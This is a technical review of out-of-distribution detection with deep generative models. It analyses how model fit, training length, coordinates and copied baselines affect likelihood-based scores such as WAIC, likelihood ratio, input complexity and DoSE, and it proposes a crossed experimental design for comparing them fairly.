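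Even models with the same architecture and equal fit can differ in detection. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it learned to separate them cleanly. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with PixelCNN++ and found that it did not lower the ID likelihood. So there are parameters that fit equally well without giving SVHN the higher likelihood, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. The fix is also narrow, since a RealNVP trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

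### A perfect model that is not the best detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example in which a better-fitting model does not always detect better, even though the distributions are known exactly. The ID data follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), so μ is its only parameter, and it fits the ID data perfectly when μ = 0.

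The detector ranks inputs by their distance from μ. For an ID input X and an OOD input Y, it ranks the pair correctly when |Y − μ| > |X − μ|, which is the same as

(Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) > 0.

The two factors are independent normal variables with means 2 and 2 − 2μ, each with variance 2. The product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative, so

AUROC = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a = Φ(√2) and b = Φ(√2(1 − μ)).

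| μ | Held-out ID NLL, nats | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.419 | 0.145 |
| 1 | 1.919 | 0.500 |
| 0 (perfect model) | 1.419 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 1.919 | 0.919 |
| −2 | 3.419 | 0.921 |
| towards −∞ | grows without limit | approaches 0.921 |

The perfect model has a lower AUROC than some worse-fitting models because it assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although an input at −2 is almost certainly ID. The ideal ranking follows the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which here equals exp(2 − 2x) and falls steadily from left to right. Moving μ to the left brings the model's ranking closer to this one. When μ lies far to the left of all the data, the density falls from left to right across the data, and the AUROC approaches its maximum of Φ(√2), or 0.921. No density on the whole line reaches this maximum exactly, because it would have to keep rising to the left forever and its integral would be infinite.

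This advantage depends on knowing where the OOD data are. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −1 would score 0.500, and one far to the left would score about 0.079. Averaged over the two OOD sets, the AUROC is 0.855 for the perfect model and 0.710 for μ = −1, and it approaches 0.5 as μ moves further left. The perfect model has the best average of any μ, so the example gives no reason to prefer bad models in general. It does show that an AUROC on one OOD set cannot be read as a measure of how good the model is.

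### The choice of coordinates

The ranking given by a perfect density also depends on how the data are represented. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the change-of-variables formula that flows use. Recoding the inputs with an invertible function lowers the density where the function spreads points apart and raises it where the function squeezes them together. The recoded inputs contain the same information, so Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method, given unlimited data and capacity, should flag the same inputs before and after recoding.

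Density-based methods don't meet this requirement, as the one-dimensional example shows. Recoding each input as Φ(x) makes the ID data uniform between 0 and 1, so a perfect model gives every input the same density and the AUROC is 0.5. Recoding each input as Φ(x − 2) instead makes a perfect model's density equal to P(x)/Q(x), which gives the maximum AUROC of 0.921. A perfect model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.5, 0.855 or 0.921 on the same data, depending on how the inputs are coded.

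Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, data in any number of dimensions can be recoded to follow a uniform distribution. Typicality tests then fail too, because every input has exactly the average NLL. Le Lan and Dinh also construct recodings that produce any chosen ranking, including the reverse of the original.

Zhang and colleagues reply that recoding can't raise the density of an input whose true density is zero, because it stays zero in any coordinates. If house numbers have zero density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model detects them however the images are coded. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume a density that is positive everywhere, so the two results don't contradict each other. Nobody can establish which assumption holds for photographs. A trained flow, however, always satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's assumption, because it maps images to a Gaussian and so gives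 every image a positive density.

Their argument applies only to continuous data. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and renaming the possible images leaves their probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN++ still scored 0.083 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN when Serrà and colleagues tested it, so the choice of coordinates can't be the only cause of the reversal.

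Fixing the coordinates doesn't remove every difficulty either. Zhang and colleagues take a two-dimensional standard Gaussian as the ID distribution. To make the OOD data, they draw points from it and flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The flip doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so ID and OOD points have the same distribution of densities under the Gaussian, and a perfect model scores 0.5. Ranking by P(x)/Q(x) would score 0.75, because half of the ID points lie where no OOD point can. They prove that every score for single inputs fails in this way on some OOD distribution.

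### Better and worse models of real data

Examples with known densities show what can happen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also uses three kinds of model to test how often it matters in practice.

The first is the mixture of Gaussians whose detection improved as the researchers degraded it. They fitted one Gaussian per ImageNet class to the features of a ResNet-50 classifier and used images from non-overlapping classes as the OOD data. With the fitted covariance, the detector measures distance relative to how much the ID features vary in each direction, so a small deviation counts heavily where they vary little. Moving the covariance towards the identity matrix makes the detector treat all directions more alike.

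The degraded models probably detected better because many of the directions are irrelevant to the OOD data. In the same paper's separate test of a distance-based detector on four classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. Choosing those directions required OOD data. How many to keep also depended on the OOD set, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

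The second kind of model is RealNVP, trained on CelebA in several sizes and tested on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was low for the models with the worst held-out likelihood, rose as likelihood improved, and then fell. Kirichenko and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.677 for a RealNVP on this pair, which is close enough to chance for small shifts between the two sets to affect it. The sizes differ in architecture as well as in fit, so fit alone may not explain the later decline. However, choosing the size with the best NLL would not have given the best detector.

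The third is a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photographs. The researchers used its diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the NLL, as the score. It did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on images of textures. The model had never trained on the texture set, yet it often reconstructed those images accurately after the researchers added noise to them. Because both results came from the same model, no single measure of its ID fit could have predicted both. Cook and colleagues' flow on ResNet50 features, also with ImageNet as the ID data, detected textures better than iNaturalist.

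The paper gives an intuitive reason why a more accurate model can be worse at OOD detection. Suppose that the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any one dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so dogs look much more like OOD data than cats do. A cruder model that distinguishes only dogs from cats would give the two equal probability, and might be better at detecting a fox as OOD.

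Some results suggest that better-fitting models detect better. Serrà and colleagues found that larger models tended to detect better, but they used a score that corrects the likelihood for image complexity, and size is only a proxy for fit. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) compares a gradient-based detector with the typicality test. Both did badly on a VAE that produced poor samples, and the paper concludes that how well the model captures the data is the main factor in detection. One poor VAE is weak evidence for such a general claim, since sample quality and NLL can diverge and the paper's other models belong to different families. The result does match the RealNVP experiment in one respect, which is that the worst models there were also poor detectors.

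The type of model can greatly affect detection even when nothing looks wrong on ID data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns a density only up to an unknown constant, on CIFAR-10. Both models gave training and held-out images similar scores, so neither appeared to overfit. The energy-based model's likelihood scored 0.529 against SVHN, far above the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues reported for PixelCNN++. The two models would be difficult to match by NLL because the energy-based model's NLL includes the unknown constant.

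### Why tabular data rarely show the reversal

Tabular data would be a good place to look for an effect of fit, because tables are usually much smaller and simpler than images. Kim and colleagues trained NICE, an early and simple flow, on 47 tabular datasets and compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors. NICE had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best method had 0.836. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, of yeast measurements, where it was 0.465. Reversals were therefore rare even if any AUROC below 0.5 counts as one, which is a looser definition than the researchers used.

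Kim and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions and to weaker correlations between features, though easier fitting might explain it. If the coordinates are independent, the average difference in log-likelihood is a sum with one term per coordinate. A reversal of a given size per coordinate therefore grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the spread of the scores typically grows only with the square root of that number. The result holds for a nearly perfect model, so it doesn't depend on estimation error.

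They tested the idea on images by reducing them to a smaller number of roughly independent components and training RealNVP on those.

| ID data / OOD data | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

With fewer components, AUROCs both above and below 0.5 moved towards 0.5. If lower dimension only improved the fit, and better fit helped detection, the last row should have improved or stayed near 1. Instead it dropped, though the information lost with the discarded components may explain part of the drop. The reversals shrank but did not disappear, so low dimension alone can't explain AUROCs well above 0.5 on most tables.

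The evidence on correlation is weaker. Kim and colleagues estimate how many dimensions the data really occupy and divide by the number of features, so a low ratio indicates strong correlation. The ratio is at most 2% for the four image sets they list and between 39% and 81% for four tabular examples. Of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 50%. That figure means little without the corresponding share for the 19 tables on which the flow ranked first or second.

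More flexible flows did not detect better. NICE beat RealNVP on every overall measure, and it beat a masked autoregressive flow on five of the seven datasets where that model trained stably. A more flexible model may overfit a small tabular dataset, so its held-out NLL may not be lower. These results are a reason not to use model capacity as a substitute for measured fit, but they don't show that better fit hurts detection.

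### What matching NLL leaves open

Matching two models' NLL on the same held-out ID data removes one real difference between them, the difference in ID misfit, KL(P‖p_θ). Their OOD misfit, KL(Q‖p_θ), and the spread of their scores can still differ.

In the one-dimensional example, the models with μ = −1 and μ = 1 both have an average ID NLL of 1.919 nats, but their OOD misfits are 4.5 and 0.5 nats and their AUROCs are 0.919 and 0.500. Since the ID data are symmetric around 0, the whole distribution of ID NLLs is also the same for both models, so no check based on ID likelihoods could distinguish them, however many held-out inputs it used.

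Image models that fit equally well may or may not behave similarly on OOD data. In evaluation mode, Song and colleagues' RealNVP fitted CIFAR-10 almost exactly as well as the 2018 Glow did. Both flows use coupling layers, and their reversals on SVHN are nearly the same size, at 1.04 and 1.08 bits per dimension. Yet switching that RealNVP to training mode changed its ID NLL by only 0.03 bits and replaced the reversal with a 7.59-bit difference in the right direction. Matching fit is more informative when the models are otherwise alike, but even then it doesn't guarantee similar scores on OOD data.

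Matching models on fit can also create a new difference between them. If one architecture fits better than another, the easiest way to equalise them is to stop training the better one early. This compares a partly trained model with a fully trained one. Stopping early can itself raise the AUROC, as Cook and colleagues' under-trained flow shows.

Unequal NLL, for its part, doesn't prove that a comparison is unfair. The two Glows in Zhang and colleagues' experiment differed by 0.22 bits per dimension but by only 0.02 in AUROC. The effect of changing models also depends on the OOD data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the plain likelihood on both RealNVP and Glow, so any difference in AUROC comes from the models:

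| ID data / OOD data | RealNVP | Glow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.031 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.025 |
| FashionMNIST / NotMNIST | 0.721 | 0.802 | 0.081 |

On FashionMNIST against NotMNIST, replacing one flow with the other changes the AUROC by more than the gains reported for many new detection scores, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN the two flows appear interchangeable.

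## Comparing scores that respond differently to fit

Two detectors that use the same trained model can benefit by different amounts from its imperfections. Most scores proposed since 2018 correct the log-likelihood for something, such as image complexity or disagreement between models. Each correction changes how a generalization gap affects the score. In the table below, "derived" means the effect follows from the formula, and "measured" means an experiment has shown it.

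| Score | What remains of the generalization gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input complexity | All of it | Derived and measured |
| Likelihood ratio | The main model's gap minus the background model's gap | Derived |
| WAIC | The average gap of several models, plus a term for their disagreement | Derived |
| Likelihood regret | The encoder's gap but not the decoder's | Derived, with indirect measurements |
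| DoSE | A shift in each of its statistics | Derived, with a small measured effect |

### The input-complexity score

Serrà and colleagues correct for the high likelihoods that models give to simple images. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p_θ(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the image after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher S means more OOD. A house number has a low NLL under a CIFAR-10 model, but a compressor such as PNG or FLIF shrinks it even more, so its S is usually higher than a photograph's.

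Because the compressor has never trained on CIFAR-10 and the split is random, training and held-out images compress equally well on average, so their mean S differs by the full generalization gap. But subtracting L removes much of the variation between images. For Glow and FLIF, log-likelihood and compressed length had a correlation of −0.90 across all the datasets in the study. With less variation, the same gap has a larger effect on the AUROC.

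On the training-versus-test control, Glow scored 0.564 with the likelihood and 0.618 with the corrected score, S. S therefore appears to beat the likelihood by 0.054 on a task with no out-of-distribution data to detect. Under the normal formula, this rise would occur if the gap stayed the same and the spread of the scores fell by nearly half. PixelCNN++ scored 0.506 with the likelihood and 0.514 with S. With 10,000 images on each side, 0.514 would be more than three standard errors above chance, so S shows an exposure effect that is mostly hidden in the likelihood.

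We can estimate how this affects a comparison with the same rough correction as before, which subtracts the control on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The OOD data here is CIFAR-100.

| Model and ID data | Likelihood | S | Lead of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, training images (measured) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.154 |
| Glow, held-out images (estimated) | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |
| PixelCNN++, training images (measured) | 0.526 | 0.535 | 0.009 |
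| PixelCNN++, held-out images (estimated) | 0.520 | 0.521 | 0.001 |

More than a quarter of the lead on Glow probably comes from exposure. Without it, S would still be clearly ahead on Glow, but the small lead on PixelCNN++ would almost disappear. This distortion occurs even when both scores use the same model, as they do in each row, but scoring held-out images prevents it.

Serrà and colleagues also report that S detects better on larger Glow models, which would suggest that it benefits from better fit, but at least one of their labels or sets of values must be wrong. The SVHN results for three model sizes, all labelled as using PNG, are 0.765, 0.783 and 0.950. The values for the largest model match the FLIF results to three decimals on every dataset, and a separate comparison of compressors gives 0.787 for PNG. If the largest model's results used FLIF, most of the increase from 0.783 to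 0.950 comes from the compressor, and the largest model is barely better than the middle one.

The choice of compressor affects S. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, S scored 0.841 with PNG, 0.493 with JPEG2000 and 0.997 with FLIF. FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, which is a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on OOD results.

### The likelihood ratio

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, subtract the log-likelihood of a second generative model, which they call the background model:

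LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p₀(x).

A lower value means the input is more OOD. The background model p₀ has the same architecture as the main model but trains on copies of the training images in which random values replace a share μ of the pixels. This noise destroys objects but leaves general features such as dark backgrounds. If both models learn those features equally well, the subtraction cancels their effect on the score.

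Applying the earlier equations for average log-likelihood to both models gives

E_P[LLR] = KL(P‖p₀) − KL(P‖p_θ)

E_Q[LLR] = KL(Q‖p₀) − KL(Q‖p_θ).

The entropies cancel, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's main explanation for the reversal no longer applies. The average scores then depend only on how well the two models fit the two datasets. The same equations apply to the input-complexity score, because a compressor acts like a model with p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is now the total compressed length in bits.

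Let G be the main model's generalization gap and G₀ the background model's, both measured on clean images. The mean LLR is then G − G₀ higher on training images than on held-out images. With invented figures of 0.08 bits per dimension for G and 0.02 for G₀, the difference is 0.06 bits per dimension.

A smaller gap can still have a larger effect on the AUROC if the score also varies less. If the standard deviation is 0.5 bits for the likelihood and 0.2 bits for the ratio (also invented numbers), the training-versus-test control has an expected AUROC of 0.545 for the likelihood and 0.584 for the ratio. The ratio would be less sensitive to exposure than the likelihood only if its standard deviation were above 0.375 bits.

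The background model's gap is likely to be small because Ren and colleagues recommend training it with noise and L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters), partly to prevent memorization. A background model with the same gap as the main one would completely cancel the effect of exposure, but it might also resemble the main model so closely that little useful signal remained. With the least noise and no regularization, the ratio scored only 0.551 on validation data in their bacterial DNA experiments, compared with 0.775 at the best setting.

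The researchers scored test images as their ID data, so exposure did not inflate their results. Training length may still have affected one of their comparisons. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ratio scored 0.994 with raw pixel values and 0.936 with rescaled values. The researchers suggest that the raw-pixel version starts from a better initialization and so learns a better background model. But the rescaled version also trained for 600,000 steps instead of 50,000, so the drop could come from the rescaling, the extra training or both.

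### WAIC and the failed replication

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, use the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) as a detector. They train five models from different random starting points and compute

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x),

where the mean and variance are over the models. A low value means more OOD. The variance penalises inputs on which the models disagree, since their likelihoods may be unreliable there.

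In statistics, WAIC estimates how much a model's average performance on its training data overstates its performance on new data. One might therefore expect it to remove the generalization gap, but scoring inputs one at a time does not do this. On training images, the mean WAIC is higher than on held-out images by

Ḡ + (V_held-out − V_train),

where Ḡ is the models' average gap and each V is the average variance on one split. All five models trained on the same images, so they may well agree more on those images than on new ones. In that case the correction would widen the gap. For example, a gap of 0.078 bits per dimension is 166 nats per CIFAR-10 image. If the models' standard deviation were 8 nats on training images and 10 on held-out ones, which are invented figures, the variance would add another 36.

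Using five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues reported a score of 0.075 against SVHN for a single model's likelihood and 1.000 for WAIC. The result puzzled them because they had argued that WAIC should not be able to detect inputs like these.

Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce the WAIC result from Choi's team in 2019, also with five Glow models. Every SVHN score overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or exceeded them, so WAIC could not identify SVHN as OOD. They noted that Choi's team had used the Adam optimizer and early stopping on a validation set, while they had used RMSProp without early stopping. They tested both differences and found that neither affected the result.

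So neither difference alone is likely to explain the discrepancy. The early-stopping test also counts against overfitting late in training as the reason the replication failed. But stopping early can only shorten training, so the test does not address underfitting. Choi's models trained for 200,000 steps and Nalisnick's for 100,000. Nalisnick's Glow also had only 3 blocks of 8 coupling layers and no normalization layers. The team does not report testing these differences, and it shows the failed replication as a histogram, without the ensemble's NLL or AUROC. The failed replication therefore leaves open whether fit caused the discrepancy.

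A small difference in how much the models disagree would be enough to explain it. In the 2018 results, SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeded CIFAR-10's by about 2,290 nats per image. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a standard deviation across models of only 48 nats (0.022 bits per dimension) on SVHN would cancel this difference if the models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10. Five models with nearly identical fit on ID data could have a standard deviation above or below 48 nats on SVHN.

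The units matter for the same reason. Dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072 before computing WAIC divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072². The models would then have to disagree by about 1.25 bits per dimension to cancel the same reversal. Two teams using different units would effectively be testing different scores. None of this shows what happened in the replication, but it identifies a possible cause that examining the optimizer or early stopping would not reveal.

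Two other attempts also failed. Ren and colleagues measured 0.146 for WAIC with PixelCNN++ on the same pair. The standard error was 0.089 for WAIC and 0.003 for the plain likelihood, which is consistent with WAIC depending heavily on which models are in the ensemble. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured 0.143 with five Glow models.

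The three failures are not fully independent, because Balaji Lakshminarayanan co-wrote all three papers and the teams may have shared code or settings. But Alexander Alemi co-wrote both the original WAIC paper and the last of the three, so at least one failure came from a team with a link to the original work. The original result may be correct for its own models, but it is a poor guide to how WAIC performs on others.

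### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit, in *Likelihood Regret*, designed a score for VAEs. A VAE's encoder maps an image x to a distribution q over codes z, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a code. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, known as the ELBO. For a given q,

ELBO(x, q) = log p_θ(x) − KL(q(z)‖p_θ(z|x)),

where p_θ(z|x) is the ideal distribution over codes for that image and decoder. The researchers hold the decoder constant and search for the q that gives each test image the highest bound. The regret is the improvement over the encoder's own choice:

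LR(x) = ELBO(x, q_best) − ELBO(x, q_encoder).

A high regret means more OOD. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

LR(x) = KL(q_encoder‖p_θ(z|x)) − KL(q_best‖p_θ(z|x)).

The log-likelihood cancels in the regret, so if the decoder gives training images a higher likelihood than held-out ones, that difference does not enter the score directly. The encoder's error on each image remains, and refitting q exposes this error instead of removing it. If the encoder works better on its training images, held-out ID images will have a higher regret than training images and look more OOD.

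The formula describes an ideal version of the score, but in practice Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods with a tighter bound that averages over several sampled codes. As the number of samples grows, both estimates approach log p_θ(x) and the measured regret shrinks towards zero. The number of samples is therefore part of the detector and has to stay the same in a comparison.

Their experiments agree with the derivation only indirectly. The larger VAEs they trained on CIFAR-10 overfitted, with a higher test NLL and a slightly lower AUROC than the baseline VAE. They attribute the lower AUROC to higher regret on held-out ID images. Larger models also differ in other ways, so overfitting may not be the only cause.

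The choice of which part of the model to refit has a far larger effect. Refitting only the encoder gave an AUROC of 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while refitting only the decoder gave 0.212. The decoder has so many parameters that it can fit almost any single image, so a large improvement in fit does little to distinguish ID from OOD images.

### Scores that combine several statistics

The basic version of DoSE, which Morningstar and colleagues introduced, is

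DoSE(x) = Σ_d log q̂_d(T_d(x)),

where T_d is one of the statistics and q̂_d is a smoothed histogram of its values on the training images. A low score means more OOD. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, log p_Z(f(x)) and log |det ∂f/∂x|. A second version replaces the histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data.

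A generalization gap shifts the statistics of held-out images away from the centre of these histograms. If a statistic is normally distributed with standard deviation s and its mean shifts by δ, its average log-density falls by δ²/(2s²). This effect is tiny for small shifts because it depends on the square of δ. For a shift of 0.08 bits and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average log-density falls by 0.013 nats, while the standard deviation of the log-density between images is about 0.7 nats.

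The likelihood alone can underestimate the effect of fit, though. A gap of 0.08 could come from a shift of +0.20 in the determinant term and −0.12 in the other term. Held-out images would then lose 0.08 nats from the determinant term alone, six times as much.

The gap usually puts DoSE at a disadvantage in the original experiments, because the histograms come from training images and the ID scores from test images. Morningstar and colleagues also compare the scores of training and validation images to check for memorization. Bomatter and colleagues found that calibrating DoSE on validation data instead of training data had little effect, changing its AUROC by at most 0.010.

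Using the terms separately can recover information that is lost in their sum. For Glow models trained on CelebA and tested with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, typicality scored 0.634 and the histogram version of DoSE scored 0.861. Nalisnick and colleagues had described the overlap in likelihoods on this pair as a fundamental limitation. It limits scores that use only the total likelihood, but DoSE also uses other information from the same model.

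Kamkari and colleagues combine the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which data can vary around an input. Their detector accepts an input only if both values are high. It follows from this design that exposure could affect the detector through the likelihood, the dimension estimate or both. Correcting only the likelihood would leave any effect on the dimension estimate in place.

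### Shared models and copied baselines

The best-known results for these scores come from different models. The table compares each score's original results with later ones, all for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

| Score | Original result | Results in later or rival papers |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 1.000 (Glow) | 0.146 (PixelCNN++), 0.143 (Glow) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.931 (PixelCNN++) | 0.064 (Glow), 0.265 (VAE) |
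| Input complexity | 0.950 (Glow) | 0.912 (VAE) |
| DoSE, histogram version | 0.973 (Glow) | 0.802 (flow matching) |

WAIC ranks first in the original results but near the bottom in most of the later ones. Differences in fit alone probably cannot explain changes this large. The models belong to different families, and the later teams did not always choose the scores' settings in the same way. Morningstar and colleagues fixed the likelihood ratio's noise level at 0.15 without tuning it. With their CIFAR-10 models, the ratio and the plain likelihood had the same AUROC to three decimals on SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100, so subtracting the background model hardly changed the ranking of images.

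Morningstar and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison among the original papers. They trained five models for each ID dataset and used the same models for every score, except that the likelihood ratio also needed background models. This removes differences in the main model, and the five runs show how much results vary with the random start, but not whether a ranking holds for another architecture. In two fair comparisons, DoSE beat typicality by 0.103 on SVHN with Glow, but by only 0.012 with Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model.

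The other papers differ in how they obtained scores for competing methods. Ren and colleagues ran the methods themselves, and Xiao and colleagues recomputed the scores for VAEs. On those VAEs, input complexity scored 0.912 on SVHN, compared with 0.875 for likelihood regret, but only 0.032 on random noise, compared with 0.994 for likelihood regret. Choi and colleagues copied their figures for ODIN, a classifier-based detector, from the original ODIN paper.

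Two papers from 2026 compare scores using shared models. Bomatter and colleagues ran typicality and DoSE on their own flow, and K and colleagues compared their scores on the same probabilistic circuits. Sharing a model is harder for some diffusion methods. Heng and colleagues' DiffPath uses a model trained on ImageNet or CelebA, while the likelihood baseline for CIFAR-10 needs a model trained on CIFAR-10. The two methods therefore differ in training data, even if the same team runs both.

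Xiao and colleagues also compared model families to explain why rival scores fail on VAEs. The average NLLs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differed by 0.49 bits per dimension for their VAE and by 1.40 for their Glow. But their Glow's NLL on CIFAR-10 was 4.05 bits per dimension, 0.70 higher than the original Glow's, so it may not represent its model family well.

Serrà and colleagues took all the rival results in their main comparison from other papers. Three of those entries show what can go wrong:

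- **Typicality:** The table lists AUROCs of 0.140 on MNIST and 0.420 on SVHN. These match the shares of two-image batches that the typicality test flagged in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, which are detection rates at a single threshold. With a 1% false-alarm rate and a concave ROC curve, flagging 42% of OOD batches implies an AUROC of at least about 0.70. In their own appendix, Serrà's team measured 0.845 for a similar two-sided test on single SVHN images. The lead of the input-complexity score over typicality is therefore closer to 0.1 than to 0.5.
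- **WAIC:** The table lists 1.000 on SVHN, ahead of the 0.950 for input complexity. The later results of 0.143 and 0.146 would reverse this ranking.
- **Likelihood ratio:** The table lists 0.912 on SVHN, while Ren and colleagues report 0.931 in their published version. That result uses PixelCNN++ and held-out ID images, while the 0.950 for input complexity uses Glow and training images. Correcting the 0.950 for exposure in the same rough way as before gives about 0.91, so the apparent lead of input complexity could come entirely from the choice of ID images.

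Copying baseline results from another paper can be misleading, even for the plain likelihood. The next table gives the likelihood's AUROC in four papers that each trained Glow on CIFAR-10.

| Work | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.529 |
| Serrà and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.621 |
| Choi and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.756 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.914 |

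The SVHN results agree to within 0.03, but the CelebA results differ by up to 0.385 even though they use the same score. Exposure to training images affects only Serrà's row and is too small to explain the range. Differences in cropping or resizing are a more likely cause, because CelebA photographs, unlike SVHN images, don't start at the right size. Heng and colleagues' experiment with blurred images showed that resizing alone can have an effect this large. A new score that reaches 0.90 on CelebA would look strong against the first three baselines but weak against the fourth.

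### Tuning with known outliers

Some scores have settings that researchers can tune, while the plain likelihood has none once the model is trained. If the tuning uses OOD examples, a comparison gives one detector information that the other lacks. The likelihood ratio needs a noise level μ and a regularization strength λ for its background model. Ren and colleagues chose them for FashionMNIST by measuring the AUROC on NotMNIST:

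| μ | λ = 0 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.433 | 0.414 |
| 0.2 | 0.426 | 0.432 | 0.777 |
| 0.3 | 0.795 | 0.489 | 0.798 |

Changing only how the background model is trained shifts the ratio's AUROC by up to 0.44. The ratio is thus very sensitive to the background model's fit, and measuring the main model's NLL would not reveal this.

The researchers then tested the chosen setting on MNIST, so they did not tune on the OOD data used for the final result. They also let the rival methods with such settings tune on NotMNIST. When they replaced NotMNIST with slightly corrupted FashionMNIST images, which require only ID data, they chose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100 instead. The ratio's AUROC on MNIST was then 0.958, compared with 0.996 for a run tuned on NotMNIST. Tuning on known outliers raised the AUROC by about 0.04 here, but even without them the ratio did far better than the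 likelihood, which had an AUROC of 0.089.

The setting chosen without outliers scored 0.958 on MNIST but only 0.414 on NotMNIST. A setting's good performance on one OOD set is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, and the small loss on MNIST may understate how much outliers help on other sets.

A detector can also be tuned through its generative model. Choi and colleagues found that a VAE trained on FashionMNIST detected every OOD dataset poorly. They traced the problem to the reconstruction term in the training objective and fixed it by reducing β, the weight of the other term, from 1 to 0.1. They had a reason for the change, but they made it after seeing poor OOD results. It also changed the training objective, so a lower ELBO would not necessarily indicate careless training. A rival score computed on the original VAE would not have benefited from this change.

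Having outliers to choose settings with can decide which kind of method detects better. In the 2018 comparison by Škvára and colleagues, generative models needed them to beat a nearest-neighbour method. Nalisnick and colleagues describe the same limitation for the paper's VAE score, which uses the likelihood of an image given its code. Without outliers, a researcher could still train the same VAE to the same NLL but would have no reliable way to find the settings that made it the better detector.

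## Designing and reporting a comparison that separates method from fit

A comparison isolates the difference between two detection scores only if nothing else changes with the score. The simplest way to ensure this is a crossed design, in which the researcher trains the same kind of model from several random seeds, saves checkpoints during training, and computes every score on every checkpoint. The results also show whether training length changes the ranking of the scores.

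### The procedure

The table lists the steps in order and what supports each one.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the splits, image processing and OOD sets | Experiments: resizing alone moved an AUROC from 0.502 to 0.999 |
| 2. Fix the stopping rule before computing any OOD score | Mostly reasoning: picking the best checkpoint afterwards favours unstable scores |
| 3. Train several models that differ only in their seed | Experiments, mainly on classifiers and on WAIC |
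| 4. Save checkpoints from underfitted to overfitted | Experiments: one flow's AUROC fell from 0.961 to 0.844 |
| 5. Compute every score on the same checkpoints and held-out inputs | Experiments: replacing RealNVP with Glow moved the likelihood's AUROC by up to 0.081 |
| 6. Compare scores in pairs within each seed and checkpoint | Reasoning from standard statistics |
| 7. Check whether the order changes with checkpoint or seed | Experiments: a Mahalanobis detector overtook its rival only after 10,000 steps |

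The full combination of these steps rests on reasoning, even though experiments support many of the parts.

The stopping rule, whether a fixed budget or the lowest validation NLL, determines which checkpoint is used for the main result. Results from the other checkpoints show how much the main result depends on that rule.

Checkpoints should be closer together early in training, for example at 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 epochs. Cook and colleagues often saw the best detection after only a few epochs, so a first checkpoint at epoch 50 could miss the peak. Training should also continue past the lowest held-out NLL, so that the set includes overfitted models. If that takes too much compute, the conclusions apply only to the training lengths tested.

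Let A(s, r, t) be the AUROC of score s on the model from seed r at checkpoint t. The basic result for two scores is the paired difference

D(r, t) = A(s₁, r, t) − A(s₂, r, t).

A seed that produces a good detector often raises both AUROCs, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part of that increase. If D has the same sign at every checkpoint and clearly exceeds the variation between seeds, training length does not explain the ranking within the range tested. If D changes sign between checkpoints, the ranking depends on training length. If D changes sign between seeds at the same checkpoint, there may be too few seeds to rank the scores.

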